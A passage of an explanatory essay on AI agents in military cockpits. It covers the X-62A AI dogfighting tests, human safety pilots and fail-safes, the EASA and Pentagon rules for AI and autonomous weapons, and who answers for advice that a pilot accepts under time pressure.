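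This method works only for dangers that can be defined by a few measurements, such as height, speed or distance from another aircraft. No such measurement distinguishes a good firing position from an ambush. A fallback can stop a badly advised aircraft from hitting the ground, but it can't improve the advice.

A safety pilot can step in for any reason, including one the engineers missed. Group Captain G. A. Miller (not the Miller of the helicopter trials), who sponsored human-factors research at Britain's Ministry of Defence, gave an example in a 1994 speech that Wright Laboratory published. As a Tornado squadron commander, he let crews fly low through bad weather on automatic terrain following because the pilot could monitor and override it, and he would not have trusted the electronics alone.

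But as McDaniel had pointed out, a pilot who has to watch the automation cannot look away from it, so ensuring safety this way loses much of the reduction in workload.

Aircraft sometimes fly with known faults. At Dryden, a team might decide that a fault was too unlikely to need fixing, or too expensive to fix, and list it as an "accepted risk" for independent reviewers to consider before the first flight. Listing a fault protects a crew only if the people handling an emergency remember it, and at Eielson nobody on the conference call used the manufacturer's warning.

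### The X-62A, from 2022 to 2024

The US Air Force's X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 also called VISTA, shows how these protections work together around an agent that nobody has proved safe. Popular Science's *Why DARPA put AI at the controls of a fighter jet* reports that AI agents, some of them learned, flew it on about a dozen sorties in December 2022. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme tested agents in close-range dogfights, including some from Shield AI and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. The Air Force Research Laboratory ran separate tests at longer range against a simulated enemy.

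The pilot in the front seat ran the tests while a safety pilot in the rear seat monitored the aircraft and its surroundings. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, DARPA's programme manager, reported no major problems but some differences from the results in simulation. Such differences are normal, as he said, but they are why thousands of simulated missions cannot replace real ones. Twelve real flights without a serious failure would show only that the failure rate was below about 22 per cent.

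In September 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. According to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, the team wrote safety algorithms for the agents and sometimes changed the flight-control software within a day. DARPA said the aircraft never broke the norms human pilots follow for safe flight.

A day is too short to show that a new version of an agent rarely fails. The report does not describe the checks that each version had to pass before take-off. Presumably the team could move so fast because fail-safes and a human pilot backed up every version.

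Officials withheld the agents' record of wins and losses, citing national security. Hefron added that asking who won did not capture the nuance of the testing. That is a fair point about a safety test, because an agent could lose every fight and still fly safely. But without the results, outsiders cannot judge whether the agents fought well enough to justify using them in a squadron.

On 2 May 2024 the Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in the front seat of the X-62A while AI flew it at more than 550 miles an hour in pursuit of a crewed jet. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that the Air Force was then planning a fleet of more than 1,000 uncrewed AI aircraft. Kendall's ride was a strong sign of confidence in the system, but it added only one flight to the evidence that the system is reliable.

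Andrew Metrick of the Center for a New American Security asked whether an agent could recover if the jet stalled or developed some other fault. On the X-62A, a safety pilot in the cockpit could deal with that. The uncrewed aircraft will have no one aboard, so the job will fall to fallback software or to a fighter pilot several miles away who has other tasks.

### The rules in late 2026

When officials described the dogfights, Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force's Test Pilot School, said that no route to flight certification existed for an aircraft controlled by machine learning. He noted that such a machine's reasoning can be opaque.

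The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Europe's civil regulator, published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. They set general standards for checking AI, for human factors and for ethics, and they cover systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. A second proposal is meant to apply these standards to particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them by 10 September, so companies developing AI cockpit aids still had only a draft to design for.

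In June 2026 EASA also extended its concept paper, which sets out its thinking ahead of the rules, to three more subjects: reinforcement learning, the method behind Centaur; advanced automation, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent; and symbolic AI, which includes if-then expert systems. EASA was still working out how to approve expert systems four decades after the first ones for cockpits.

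EASA's rules do not bind military aircraft, which air forces clear for flight themselves. Duke described the American practice for military and research aircraft as a series of design reviews, then tests, then a flight readiness review by engineers from outside the project. The Pentagon's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, bases the amount of checking on how severe the worst result would be and how much control the software has. Britain required a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. At the 1994 workshop, Brian Sherwood Jones of the British company BAeSEMA proposed adding a checklist of the hazards that arise when people and machines make decisions together.

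Weapons come under a separate Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Most new weapons of this kind need approval from senior officials before development and again before they enter service. A system must be tested again if machine learning changes how it operates.

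That definition does not cover an aid that recommends a shot but leaves the pilot to choose the target and fire. The directive sets no minimum time for the pilot to consider the advice. The safety standard and the weapons policy both make approval easier if a person keeps the decision, so a developer has a good reason to leave a "fire" button in the design, whether or not the pilot can judge the advice.

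### Who answers for the advice

Air forces had been arguing about this since the first associates. In April 1987, US Air Force speakers told two British audiences about sharing work between a pilot and an "electronic crewmember". People in both audiences asked whether the pilot would always be in charge and why a pilot was needed at all. The American, British and German air forces held a workshop on the subject in 1988, followed by others in 1990 and 1994. Wright Laboratory helped to organise the third, titled *Can We Trust the Team?*

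The aircrew who came in 1994 accepted an electronic crewmember on the conditions that it not surprise them and that they always be in charge. Miller agreed, arguing that people could respond to the unexpected in ways that a computer might classify as illogical, and so surprise an enemy.

In the traditional view, the person in charge is responsible, so a pilot who can refuse advice answers for accepting it. This has advantages, because everyone knows in advance who is responsible, and that person can stop a mistake and, unlike a program, can be disciplined. The threat of blame might also make pilots check more carefully, although Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they made pilots formally accountable.

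Sherwood Jones complained that work on safety-critical systems concentrated almost entirely on the machine, and that the operator's role as "fall guy for design inadequacies" was becoming formally recognised. Miller gave an example in his speech, though he used it to make a point about buying equipment. The Jaguar attack aircraft's navigation and attack system was so poorly integrated that people thought it had contributed to several fatal accidents. A better one took almost ten years to arrive, and until then pilots had to make up for the poor design.

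Consent also means less when time is short. In the earlier example of five independent inputs, each correct 98 per cent of the time, about 9.6 per cent of recommendations rest on at least one false input. A pilot with time to check one input, and who checks it perfectly, reduces that to

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8 per cent.

The pilot has consented every time but removed less than a fifth of the bad recommendations. With several minutes to decide, the same pilot might check all five inputs and remove nearly all the bad recommendations. So the traditional view is reasonable for a route that a crew studies before accepting, but hard to defend for a shot that a pilot approves in three seconds.

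One of the 1994 discussion groups was too optimistic about complacency. Its members thought it ought not to be a major problem, since everyone intended the pilot to be in control. But pilots can be complacent while in control, as were the airline pilots who accepted a poor route between two thunderstorms.

Miller wanted machines to make routine decisions alone where a mistake would be tolerable, and he warned that too much caution would overload the pilot again. He also worried about young pilots whose training had taught them to trust automatic systems, in some cases more than their own judgement. An air force that trains pilots this way can hardly put all the blame on them for trusting the system.

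The people who had time to think about the fastest decisions are mostly outside the cockpit. They include the engineers who chose which factors the aid would use, the reviewers who accepted its known faults and the commander who authorised its use. Miller took on part of the responsibility for such decisions when he sent Tornado crews out on terrain-following radar. The pilot should still answer for ignoring a plain warning or using an aid where the rules forbid it.

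Miller noted that rules of engagement often required pilots to identify a target by eye before attacking, partly because commanders did not trust the sensors. He doubted that better machines would give pilots much more freedom, because politicians also use those rules to control events on the battlefield.

Dividing responsibility for a mistake requires a record of what the aid showed, what data it had and how long the pilot had to respond. One group in 1994 wanted the electronic crewmember's actions to be traceable after each mission, but gave debriefing a low priority. Investigators could trace an expert system's mistake back to a faulty rule or reading. If the aid were a trained network, they could replay the moment and change one input at a time. If removing a false radar report changes the advice from "fire" to "hold", they have found the cause of the mistake and can ask whether the pilot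 could have noticed it.
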